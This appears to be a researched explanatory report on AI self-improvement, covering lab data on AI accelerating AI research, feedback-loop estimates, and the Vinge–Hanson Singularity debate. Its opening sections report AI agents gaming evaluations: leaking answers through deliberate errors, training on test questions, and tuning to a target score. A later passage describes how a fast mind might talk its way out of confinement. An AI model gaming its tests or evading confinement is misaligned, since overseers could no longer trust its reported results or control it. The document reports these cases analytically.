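A self-improvement loop can make a flawed test much more damaging, because each generation of agents is built from the highest scorers of the last. Suppose a real improvement adds one or two points to an agent's score, and a trick that fools the test adds 20. The first agent to find the trick will probably outscore the others, and most later agents will then descend from it. Their scores may keep rising without the agents getting any better at the task or at improving themselves.

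The blog overview describes other cases of cheating from 2026. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, which gave AI systems a day to build a working agent, one system built a program that failed on purpose so that its error messages would reveal the answers. In PostTrainBench, where agents had to train a language model further, some trained it on the test questions and others downloaded an already trained model. The best run reached 23% of the human baseline on average, but agents beat human experts on the one task whose score was hard to cheat. The overview adds that stronger models cheat more often and more subtly.

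METR's agents also tried to cheat in early versions of its NanoGPT task, so METR put the timer and the final test in files the agents couldn't edit. The agents still found changes that worked only near the exact target score, such as freezing part of the network just before the end of the run. The maintainer rejected these as brittle.

Preventing an agent from changing its test makes the results more believable, but people still decide what counts as better, and the agent can't correct a bad test. Some researchers are trying to let both the agent and the test improve. Zhang and colleagues cite the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops its evaluators alongside its agents but keeps the evaluators fixed for a period at a time.

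### An introspection threshold?

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang and colleagues argue that current self-improvement loops stall partly because the systems can't examine themselves well enough. They propose an "introspection threshold", by analogy with von Neumann's critical size for machines that build other machines. To keep improving itself, a system would need an adequate description of itself and the ability to use that description to simulate how it works and choose what to change. Below the threshold, its improvements may remain partial, depend on outside tests, or turn into decline.

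The argument starts from a 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain its own code and compute with it. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself before changing itself, and prove that this program is equivalent, in a defined sense, to a Gödel machine. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a proposed change is an improvement, so a program with access to its own code would still need to test its changes.

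Zhang and colleagues propose this threshold on theoretical grounds and have not shown by experiment that it exists. They think today's language models fall below it because the models have only partial access to their own workings, but they acknowledge that this doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits their account, since it could read all of its scaffold but none of its model's weights. A simpler explanation, that the model never changed and the scaffold could only be improved so far, fits equally well.

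It is also unclear whether a system needs to understand itself to build a better one. Engineers can't fully explain how neural networks work, yet they improve them by training many versions and comparing the results. An AI system could develop its successor the same way.

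## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

METR's and Karpathy's agents improved only small models. At the companies that build the leading models, AI agents write much of the code for the next models, so a real improvement loop should appear there first. The companies' figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. AI may do a large share of the work without making the staff much faster, and faster staff may not produce better models much sooner.

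*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold speedup of research labour as AI help that is as useful to a company as having all its employees work five times faster, when the company can spend as much on AI help as on salaries. Progress would speed up by much less. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third for labour, a fivefold gain in labour raises research effort by about 70%.

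### Who writes the code

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its production software in May. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts only lines it can trace to Claude. Because its tracing has gaps and automatic tools wrote some of the other lines, people may have written much less than 20%. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

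The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose an engineer spends a quarter of the day typing code and the rest deciding what to build, reading results and talking to colleagues. If Claude takes over all the typing, it writes 100% of the code, but the engineer works only a third faster.

The number of lines of code that a typical Anthropic engineer added each day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because line counts measure quantity rather than quality. Staff also use Claude for work they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to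 make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to them for that long, so they did not save it four years of work.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully and developers are known to overestimate how much AI helps them.

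### Research beyond writing code

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. The results can still be compared across models because they all started from the same code.

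Cunningham and colleagues note that, in the companies' own reports, recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Anthropic reports better results from daily use. On its staff's most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, Claude took about two hours to find an obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally take two to three days. But another Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes, and staff choose which problems to give Claude.

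In April 2026 Anthropic let Claude agents run a research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

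Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, but Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher chose poorly, which gave the model an advantage. Anthropic took 129 such moments from real research sessions and showed each model the session up to that point. A separate Claude model that knew how the session had ended then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly at one moment in ten, the model would do better than them at about 24% of all moments.

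The rise from 51% for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 to 64% five months later is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that models' research judgement is improving, though it was still well below that of a researcher on a good day.

Anthropic argues that the speed-up would continue even if Claude never developed good research taste. It says most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude can already do much of this. People would then only need to set directions, and each person could direct much more work than before. This is a good argument for a lasting gain in speed. But Anthropic also calls the acceleration "compounding", which would require each new model to add a further gain at least comparable to the last.

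As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, so a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before the company accepts them. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. Staff also have far more new ideas and tools than they can follow up.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The first of these is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's work on a scale that Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement, and two of the levels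 in between matter most here:

- At AL3, AI "collaborates": it does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads": it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as the stage where AI finds a problem, works out what to do, then builds, tests and deploys a solution with nobody involved.

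Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The result also depends on how the company divides its work into tasks. If it counted "develop the next model" as one task, Claude would lead 0% of the work, but dividing the same project into hundreds of small tasks could put many of them at AL4. Economists often use O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations, but Epoch AI found its task descriptions far too broad to track the automation of AI research and published a more detailed list in June 2026.

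Even an accurate index would leave the speed-up uncertain. Suppose a team used to spend 100 hours a week on tasks that now divide in the same proportions as Anthropic's. The 26 hours of tasks that Claude leads now take the team 2.6 hours of supervision, and the ten hours below AL3 are unchanged. If collaboration with Claude halves the time for the other 64 hours, the team needs 44.6 hours and works 2.2 times as fast. If collaboration saves no time, because checking Claude's work takes as long as doing it, the team needs 76.6 hours and works 1.3 times as fast.

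Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. They are not equivalent to 30,000 extra researchers, since many agents may work on parts of one task. People can watch only a little of this work. Automatic monitoring flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a person.

### OpenAI's research intern

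On 6 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in its post "Research acceleration" that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still choose the research priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from the post showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $50 in April, $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guessed that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Over 250 working days, $600 a day is $150,000 a year per researcher.

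Spending on agents is an input to research, and it can rise because a new model costs more to run. It is still some evidence that agents are useful, since a sensible company would spend the money on extra staff or chips if it expected more from them. But OpenAI could be overestimating what its agents contribute, and the dollar amounts depend on the price it puts on its own models.

### Trials, surveys and the pace of progress

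Outside researchers have tested whether people can judge their own speed-up. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools on. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them about 20% of their time. The trial tested early-2025 tools on people who already knew their code, so it is a poor guide to what agents could do in late 2026. It is still a strong reason to distrust self-reports, including Anthropic's fourfold figure.

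In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff may have reported more because they had a stronger model, or because the work or the wording of the question differed. Cunningham and colleagues think that the size of these self-reported gains is hard to interpret but that the upward trend is clear.

If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, models should also be improving faster than before. Anthropic points out that the length of task AI can complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. In its examples, Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed roughly 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. Those figures imply a doubling about every 2.7 months in the first year and every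 four months in the second.

Progress between these three models was therefore faster in the year when Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, and time horizons are rough measurements. But the change from seven months to about four seems to have come before coding agents could have caused much of it. Spending on chips grew quickly throughout, which makes the effect of AI even harder to isolate.

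### Is the feedback strong enough?

To judge whether such gains can sustain themselves, Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

For the returns to research they use a value of 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year.

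They use 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, based on Epoch AI's data. In that data, doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points to its ECI score, or about 6.5 points for each increase by a factor of e. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, because a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips.

They found almost no evidence on how much research effort rises with capability, so they calculated how large this response would have to be for progress to accelerate. With the other two values at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. At that threshold, doubling efficiency raises capability by 4.5 points, which roughly doubles research effort. This is just enough to keep the pace steady when the returns to research are 1.

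Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the ECI than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over those 16 points, as the poll suggests, the average gain was about 9% a point, compounded. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same points to reach the threshold. The product of the three values is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, so the loop falls well short of sustaining itself.

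The result depends heavily on the returns to research, and published estimates of these returns differ widely. The table shows the threshold for several values. Its last two columns give the product of the three terms if AI has doubled research effort (the top of the range in METR's survey) or quadrupled it.

| Returns to research | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point | Product with a twofold gain | Product with a fourfold gain |
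|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 2.1 | 7% | 0.59 | 1.18 |

With returns of 1.5, each point needs to add only about 10%, slightly more than the 9% estimate. With returns of 2.1, the value implied by the highest published estimate of algorithmic progress, a fourfold gain would be more than enough. A twofold gain would be too small in every row.

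### Reasons to doubt the 9%

Several problems suggest that 9% is too high. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely to be an overestimate. It also applies only to staff. If labour has a weight of one third, the gain raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% per ECI point, and the product of the three terms falls to 0.19. The dates also don't match exactly, because the poll asked about Mythos Preview and the 16 points run to Opus 4.8.

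Averaging over 16 points could understate the current gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect that gain to increase as models improve, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points had added nothing and the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight, each of those eight would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The poll result is therefore consistent with a loop that is already self-sustaining, if the fourfold gain is real and applies to research effort as a whole.

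Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the gain without a survey. They treat AI research labour as the compute used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a term for the quality of each one. The gain in research effort per ECI point is a quality exponent multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Epoch AI research from 2023 on the trade-off between training and running models implies an exponent between 0.15 and 0.3. For the gain to reach 0.15 per ECI point, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers with the higher exponent, and all of it with the lower one.

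OpenAI may be moving in that direction. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The current share is unclear without the starting figure, since 100-fold growth would bring a share of 0.1% to 10% but a share of 0.01% to only 1%. At a 10% share of research spending and an exponent of 0.3, each ECI point would add only 3%. The exponent is also out of date and combines results from two studies with different tasks and models.

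Rapid growth in spending on agents also affects the value of 1 for the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that total research effort still grew threefold a year, because their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, when companies spent little on coding agents. If effort now grows much faster but algorithmic efficiency doesn't, the returns have fallen below 1 and the threshold has risen.

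The value of 6.5 is too high if better algorithms add less capability when training runs don't grow, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest. If the value were 3, for example, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about a third. The choice of ECI scale doesn't matter much here, because stretching it would raise one of the last two terms and lower the other by the same proportion.

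The calibration also leaves out the slower loops through revenue and chips, which could only make the threshold easier to reach. In a METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It is weak evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining in 2026, and it gives almost no basis for estimating how far away the threshold is.

### What companies would need to publish

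How much research effort responds to AI capability is both the most important number and the least known. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial to measure how much each improvement in capability raises researchers' productivity. They also ask companies to report the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how autonomous agents perform on real training problems, since benchmark questions differ from the problems staff face. Interviewing staff about where AI still fails would be cheaper.

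For the returns to research, companies could publish:

- the compute they have used to train each model since 2024, which outsiders need to estimate algorithmic progress;
- how their research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI agents, and how each part has grown;
- the number of researchers and engineers separately, by seniority, since total headcount includes many people who do no research;
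- total research spending each year, with a price index to correct for falling chip prices and rising wages.

To check the value of 6.5, researchers need estimates of algorithmic efficiency for training runs of several sizes. Some of the other figures are probably easy for a company to collect. Anthropic has already published the share of its AI research compute that goes to safety work (about 6% in one week of July 2026), so it could presumably also publish the share that goes to running its agents.

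Companies also have reasons to keep such data private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to evidence about how much AI was speeding up its work. Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

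## Why would superhuman intelligence make the future hard to predict?

Better data could reduce the uncertainty about how much AI is speeding up its own development, but it might not remove the limit on prediction that Vinge described.

### The opaque wall

Vinge's main evidence came from hard science-fiction writers, who he said felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations led to a near future they could not imagine, because superhuman minds would probably arrive before people had settled even the nearest planets. Vinge called the Singularity a point where "our models must be discarded".

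Most forecasts depend on unstated assumptions about human minds. A population forecast for 2100 assumes that people will keep having children for roughly the same reasons as now. An economic forecast assumes that people will do the inventing. If something more intelligent takes over the inventing, the forecast can fail even if it fitted past data well.

But the failure of existing models doesn't mean that no model could work, and Vinge suggests both. In a passage from one of his books, quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he says that extrapolation will break down "and new models must be applied", and then that the world will "pass beyond our understanding". Forecasting would still be worthwhile if it only needed new models, but not if the world were beyond understanding.

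The writers' difficulty is also weaker evidence of unpredictability than it seems. A novelist has to decide what a superhuman character does and says in each scene, but a forecaster may only need to know whether a superhuman intelligence will get what it wants.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind like ours that runs faster. He introduced the term while arguing that people could not safely confine such a machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. For every minute the masters experience, the prisoner has almost two years to think of advice that sounds helpful and leads to escape.

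People could in principle follow the reasoning of a weakly superhuman mind, because it takes only steps that a person could take, but in practice it would be unpredictable because it takes so many of them. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at a million times human speed, three weeks is more than 57,000 years of thought.

Vinge used a dog to explain how *strong superhumanity*, a better kind of mind, differs from a faster mind. At a million times normal speed, a dog's mind would live through a thousand years in under nine hours, but he doubted this would produce any human insight. Rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result.

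Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to life after the Singularity. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. Ordinary ideas of good and evil would fit such minds badly, because those ideas assume separate, lasting minds that communicate through narrow channels. For example, it is hard to say who must keep a promise if the mind that made it has since merged with two others and split into five.

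The dog example shows that speed alone does not produce every kind of insight, but not that the gap between superhuman minds and people would be like the gap between people and dogs. Whether the two gaps would be alike became a central point of dispute in 1998.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Yudkowsky agreed with Vinge that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do, but argued that we can still know something about it. He used the term *Vingean uncertainty* for this state of knowledge, in which we become less sure of the agent's individual actions but more sure of where they will lead.

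A chess player can't predict every move of a much stronger opponent. A 400-point Elo advantage multiplies the expected odds by ten, so the stronger player should score 10/11, or about 0.91 points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If the weaker player could predict all the stronger one's moves, they could play those moves themselves and score 0.5 on average instead of 0.09. The weaker player may still guess many moves correctly, such as the recapture of a lost queen, but must miss some of the moves that decide games.

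The result becomes easier to predict as the gap widens:

| Rating advantage | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A small advantage is therefore little help in predicting a game. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. That score corresponds to an advantage of only about 58 Elo points, and six games are too few to measure it well. Nobody could have been confident of the moves or the winner before the match.

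A strong chess player is unpredictable in a different way from a dice roll. Arbital, a reference site on AI safety, illustrates this with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think the chess computer Deep Blue is to play each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. You have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you should expect very different results from their games.

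Suppose that on every turn you give a 3% chance to a move that looks like a blunder, in case Deep Blue has seen something you missed. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using your probabilities, has about a 70% chance of playing such a move at least once in 40 moves. Deep Blue will play one only if its search finds that it is good. A surprising move should therefore make you more pessimistic about your chances if you are playing Deep Blue, and more optimistic if you are playing RandomBlue.

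### From the chessboard to the world

Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had built it to choose moves likely to lead to a win. We often use the same kind of knowledge about people. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know, and he can predict that they will get there even though he can't predict the turns.

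A passenger who doesn't know the driver's destination can predict only that the car will end up wherever the driver wants to go. Similarly, if we know only that a system is superhuman, we know that it is good at achieving its aims, but not what they are. Even knowing the aim may not be enough. In chess, winning is all that matters, but a system that aims to make a company profitable might do so by inventing a better product or by deceiving its customers.

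The world also has no fixed list of legal moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a chess program will constantly surprise a novice on the board, but the novice knows that it won't knock the board over. A more general system might find a kind of action that nobody had considered. In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, extra intelligence doesn't make the result harder to predict, because two careful players always draw.

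People can learn something about an agent without knowing its goal. Arbital's example is a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We might infer that the pipes need to keep their shape and the cables carry electricity efficiently, and conclude that an intelligent designer built the machine, without knowing what it was for. Efficient use of energy helps with almost any aim, so we may be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals. But we could recognise a machine as efficient without knowing whether it was building hospitals or weapons.

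Yampolskiy (2019) goes beyond chess and claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. This result would not rule out predictions that are rough or only usually right, which are the kind forecasters normally make.

A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that someone could predict Deep Blue's next move by working through all its calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but it would take an absurd amount of time, and the person would be playing as well as Deep Blue by carrying out its search. The principle applies to predicting a system's actions with less computation than running the system would take.

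The principle matters for recursive self-improvement because a system that designs a more capable successor can't know exactly what that successor will do. It has to approve the design on more general grounds, as Deep Blue's programmers did. Those programmers wrote the program's goal themselves, whereas engineers who train today's neural networks have to infer the networks' goals from their behaviour.

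### The exchange of September 1998

Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he describes inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. The debate then continued from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, who hoped technology would free people from their biological limits.

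Vinge was used to hearing that machines would never match people, but this time the most common criticism was of his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He defended a milder version of the claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and harder to understand. He still supported the strong version, but only by intuition.

Hanson argued that goldfish can't understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. People can, he said, so they should be able to understand the general nature of a more capable mind if someone explains it. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this, and that a view like Hanson's had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He imagined a superhuman with a conscious self no deeper than a person's but extraordinarily good intuition, because a vast unconscious system did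 most of its thinking.

Hanson's argument is good, but it is about understanding rather than prediction. A chess student can learn how a grandmaster thinks and still fail to predict the next move. Vinge and Hanson could therefore both be right, as long as Vinge claims only that the details of the future are hard to predict.

In a post on 7 September, Hal Finney considered the common analogy that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998). Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, but they have working models of the world. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, some of whom would try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done well from living with humans. If insects can predict the aspects of our behaviour that matter to them, we might do the same with posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

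Finney's analogy is less comforting than he suggests. Insects adapted to their surroundings over an immense number of generations, and people might not have that long to adapt to superhuman machines. A butterfly's instincts also help only against certain dangers, such as someone with a net, and not against a farmer who ploughs up the meadow.

Hanson's post of the same day narrowed the dispute. Vinge had mostly convinced Hanson that he did not literally mean "unknowable". Hanson thought most people would accept that our descendants might become very hard to imagine after a billion years of improving their technology. Vinge's radical claim was that it could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson took the argument for this to be that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and raised two objections based on economic growth:

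- Progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years, although human brains ran no faster.
- Computers had become much faster over the last century, and progress had hardly sped up.

Finney replied that there might not yet have been enough computers to make a difference. If their total power grew to thousands and then millions of times that of all human brains, problem-solving might improve on a similar scale. Hanson answered that even if computing power dominated the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy might double only every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. He also thought society's ability to absorb new ideas had long limited growth.

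Hanson's figure is still dramatic, since an economy that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade. But a forecaster could describe that growth in familiar terms and look for the usual limits on it. Finney's reply points to the weakness that Yudkowsky attacked in his later debate with Hanson. Past growth rates come from a time when people did nearly all the thinking.

In his reply of 16 September, Vinge reduced his thesis to two claims. He said that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He said these claims put no restrictions on what the posthuman world would be like. He then ranked several scenarios by likelihood, starting with a very fast takeoff from many small networked processors, followed by no Singularity at all because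 people never learn to manage complex software. These scenarios are about whether and how the transition begins, so they don't contradict his claim that progress after it would be harder to understand.

Hanson gave up that day with the words "O.K. Uncle". He complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about speed. In a message that Hanson quoted on 11 September, Yudkowsky had already called Vinge's view correct but too abstract to debate until someone added a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge.

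Michael Lorrey suggested replacing the wall with a horizon. He argued that people would see further ahead as their intelligence improved, so nobody would ever reach the Singularity. Vinge agreed on 19 September that someone who became superhuman might see it that way, but he still preferred "singularity" because human flexibility had been enough to cope with past changes, whereas this one would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. He also doubted that whoever saw the horizon recede would still be the same person. He thought that a child may contain everything that was in the embryo, but that it would be odd to say the embryo had simply improved its view.

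Yudkowsky made his main contribution on 18 September, after Hanson had criticised his model of ever-faster computer progress. He asked whether Hanson would accept that the world in a million years might be as unknowable to us as if it had gone through a Singularity. If so, he argued, they disagreed only about speed, and feedback between technology and intelligence would make change much faster than human experience suggested. He predicted that the Singularity would come between an hour and a year after the first machine with superhuman scientific abilities, but gave little argument for this bold forecast. On the same day he wrote a parody in biblical style, in which the mathematician, the economist and the programmer each see the Singularity in terms of their own field, and none sees all of it.

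### How much could people still know?

People already live with things that no individual fully understands. Damien Sullivan argued in the 1998 exchange that companies are a kind of superhuman intelligence. He had heard that no one person could understand a whole Boeing 747, yet companies build them. A passenger who knows nothing about engines can still confidently predict that the plane will land safely. This is only partly reassuring, because teams of people do understand the 747 and can explain its parts to one another, and there might be no such team for a superhuman design.

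Physical law would also rule out some futures. Vinge once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively check would be attainable after the Singularity. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave counterexamples, and Vinge accepted that some clear goals would remain out of reach. Sending a signal faster than light is very probably one of them.

Greater intelligence would not remove every limit on prediction. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. If an observer knows the position to within the width of an atom, the uncertainty grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. An observer whose measurement was a thousand times less precise could still predict seven or eight bounces, only about four fewer.

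Unlike a perfect chess player, a superhuman mind may fail through bad luck if its plan depends on next month's weather or exactly how a crowd will react, so we should be less confident that such a plan will succeed. But it might choose plans that don't depend on such things, much as a good pinball player can't predict 20 bounces but can use the flippers to keep the ball in play.

Forecasters can also reason from scarcity. Energy and material will be limited at any given time, and if many agents compete for them, those that use them well will tend to outcompete the rest. Finney thought Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might lead to the kind of simple conclusion that people could draw about posthumans. But the reasoning depends on competition. A single system that had defeated all its rivals could waste resources without being replaced, and we could not predict what it would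 use its energy for just from knowing the limit on how much it has.

Total unpredictability would also be a problem for Vinge's own essay, which warns of extinction but hopes that people can set initial conditions that make a good outcome more likely. If nothing could be known about life after the Singularity, there would be no reason to prefer one set of initial conditions to another, as Nick Bostrom objected in a 1998 comment on Vinge. Optimists who expect immortality and abundance would face the same problem.

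Vinge could reply that he offered extinction only as a possibility, which doesn't require a forecast. This possibility shows that the danger exists, but not that people should do anything about it. If people knew nothing about the future, they would have no reason to think slowing down was more likely to prevent a disaster than to prevent the cure for one. A warning gives people a reason to act only if some outcomes are more likely than others, or if some actions make the bad ones less likely.

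Vinge still speculated about what superhuman minds might be like. He attached to his 1998 answers a scenario he had written for a science fiction convention two years earlier. In it, superhuman minds behave partly like bacteria, which exchange genes so freely that useful solutions survive even when the organisms that carried them lose out, and partly like companies, which merge and divide while their knowledge carries on. He called the scenario "one possible flavor of unknowability", and marked the phrase as a joke.

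### The narrower claim

What survives is close to Vinge's mild version. How much people can foresee depends on the question they ask:

| Question about a superhuman future | Could people answer it now? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone send signals faster than light? | Very probably not | Known physics forbids it |
| Will a system with a known aim and a large advantage achieve it? | Probably, where luck matters little | A strong player's result is easier to predict than its moves |
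| Which methods or inventions will it use? | Mostly not | Finding them would take similar ability |
| What will it aim for? | Only with evidence about how people built it and how it behaves | Intelligence alone doesn't determine aims |
| What will life be like for minds that merge and divide? | Hardly at all | Nobody has had a comparable experience |

None of these answers depends on whether the change takes a month or a century. But a slow transition would give people time to correct their models, while a fast one might leave them with whatever they had worked out beforehand. Vinge said that speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft takeoff.

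Vinge also came to value the kind of forecast that Hanson wanted to make. According to Hanson, Vinge praised the "spectacular insights" in an article Hanson later wrote on the economics of the singularity. Vinge said that by concentrating on economics, Hanson had avoided much of the subject's "distracting weirdness", although some of it remained in the later part of the article.

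## What have forecasters predicted, and how have they done?

Vinge doubted that anyone could predict life after the Singularity, but he was willing to predict when it would arrive, as Good had been. Enough time has passed to check both men's dates.

### Good's and Vinge's dates

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. Nobody built one, but a single outcome is weak evidence about anyone's judgement. Forecasters often grade a probability with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If Good meant 60%, his score is 0.36, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50% and 1 for someone who was certain the machine would be built.

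In March 1993 Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's reasoning supports a later window than the one he chose. The majority view at the 1992 workshop he cites implies that hardware would match the brain between 2002 and 2032. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so intelligent machines would need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. If they needed ten times the brain's power, and hardware power doubled every two years, the range would shift almost seven years later, to 2009–2039.

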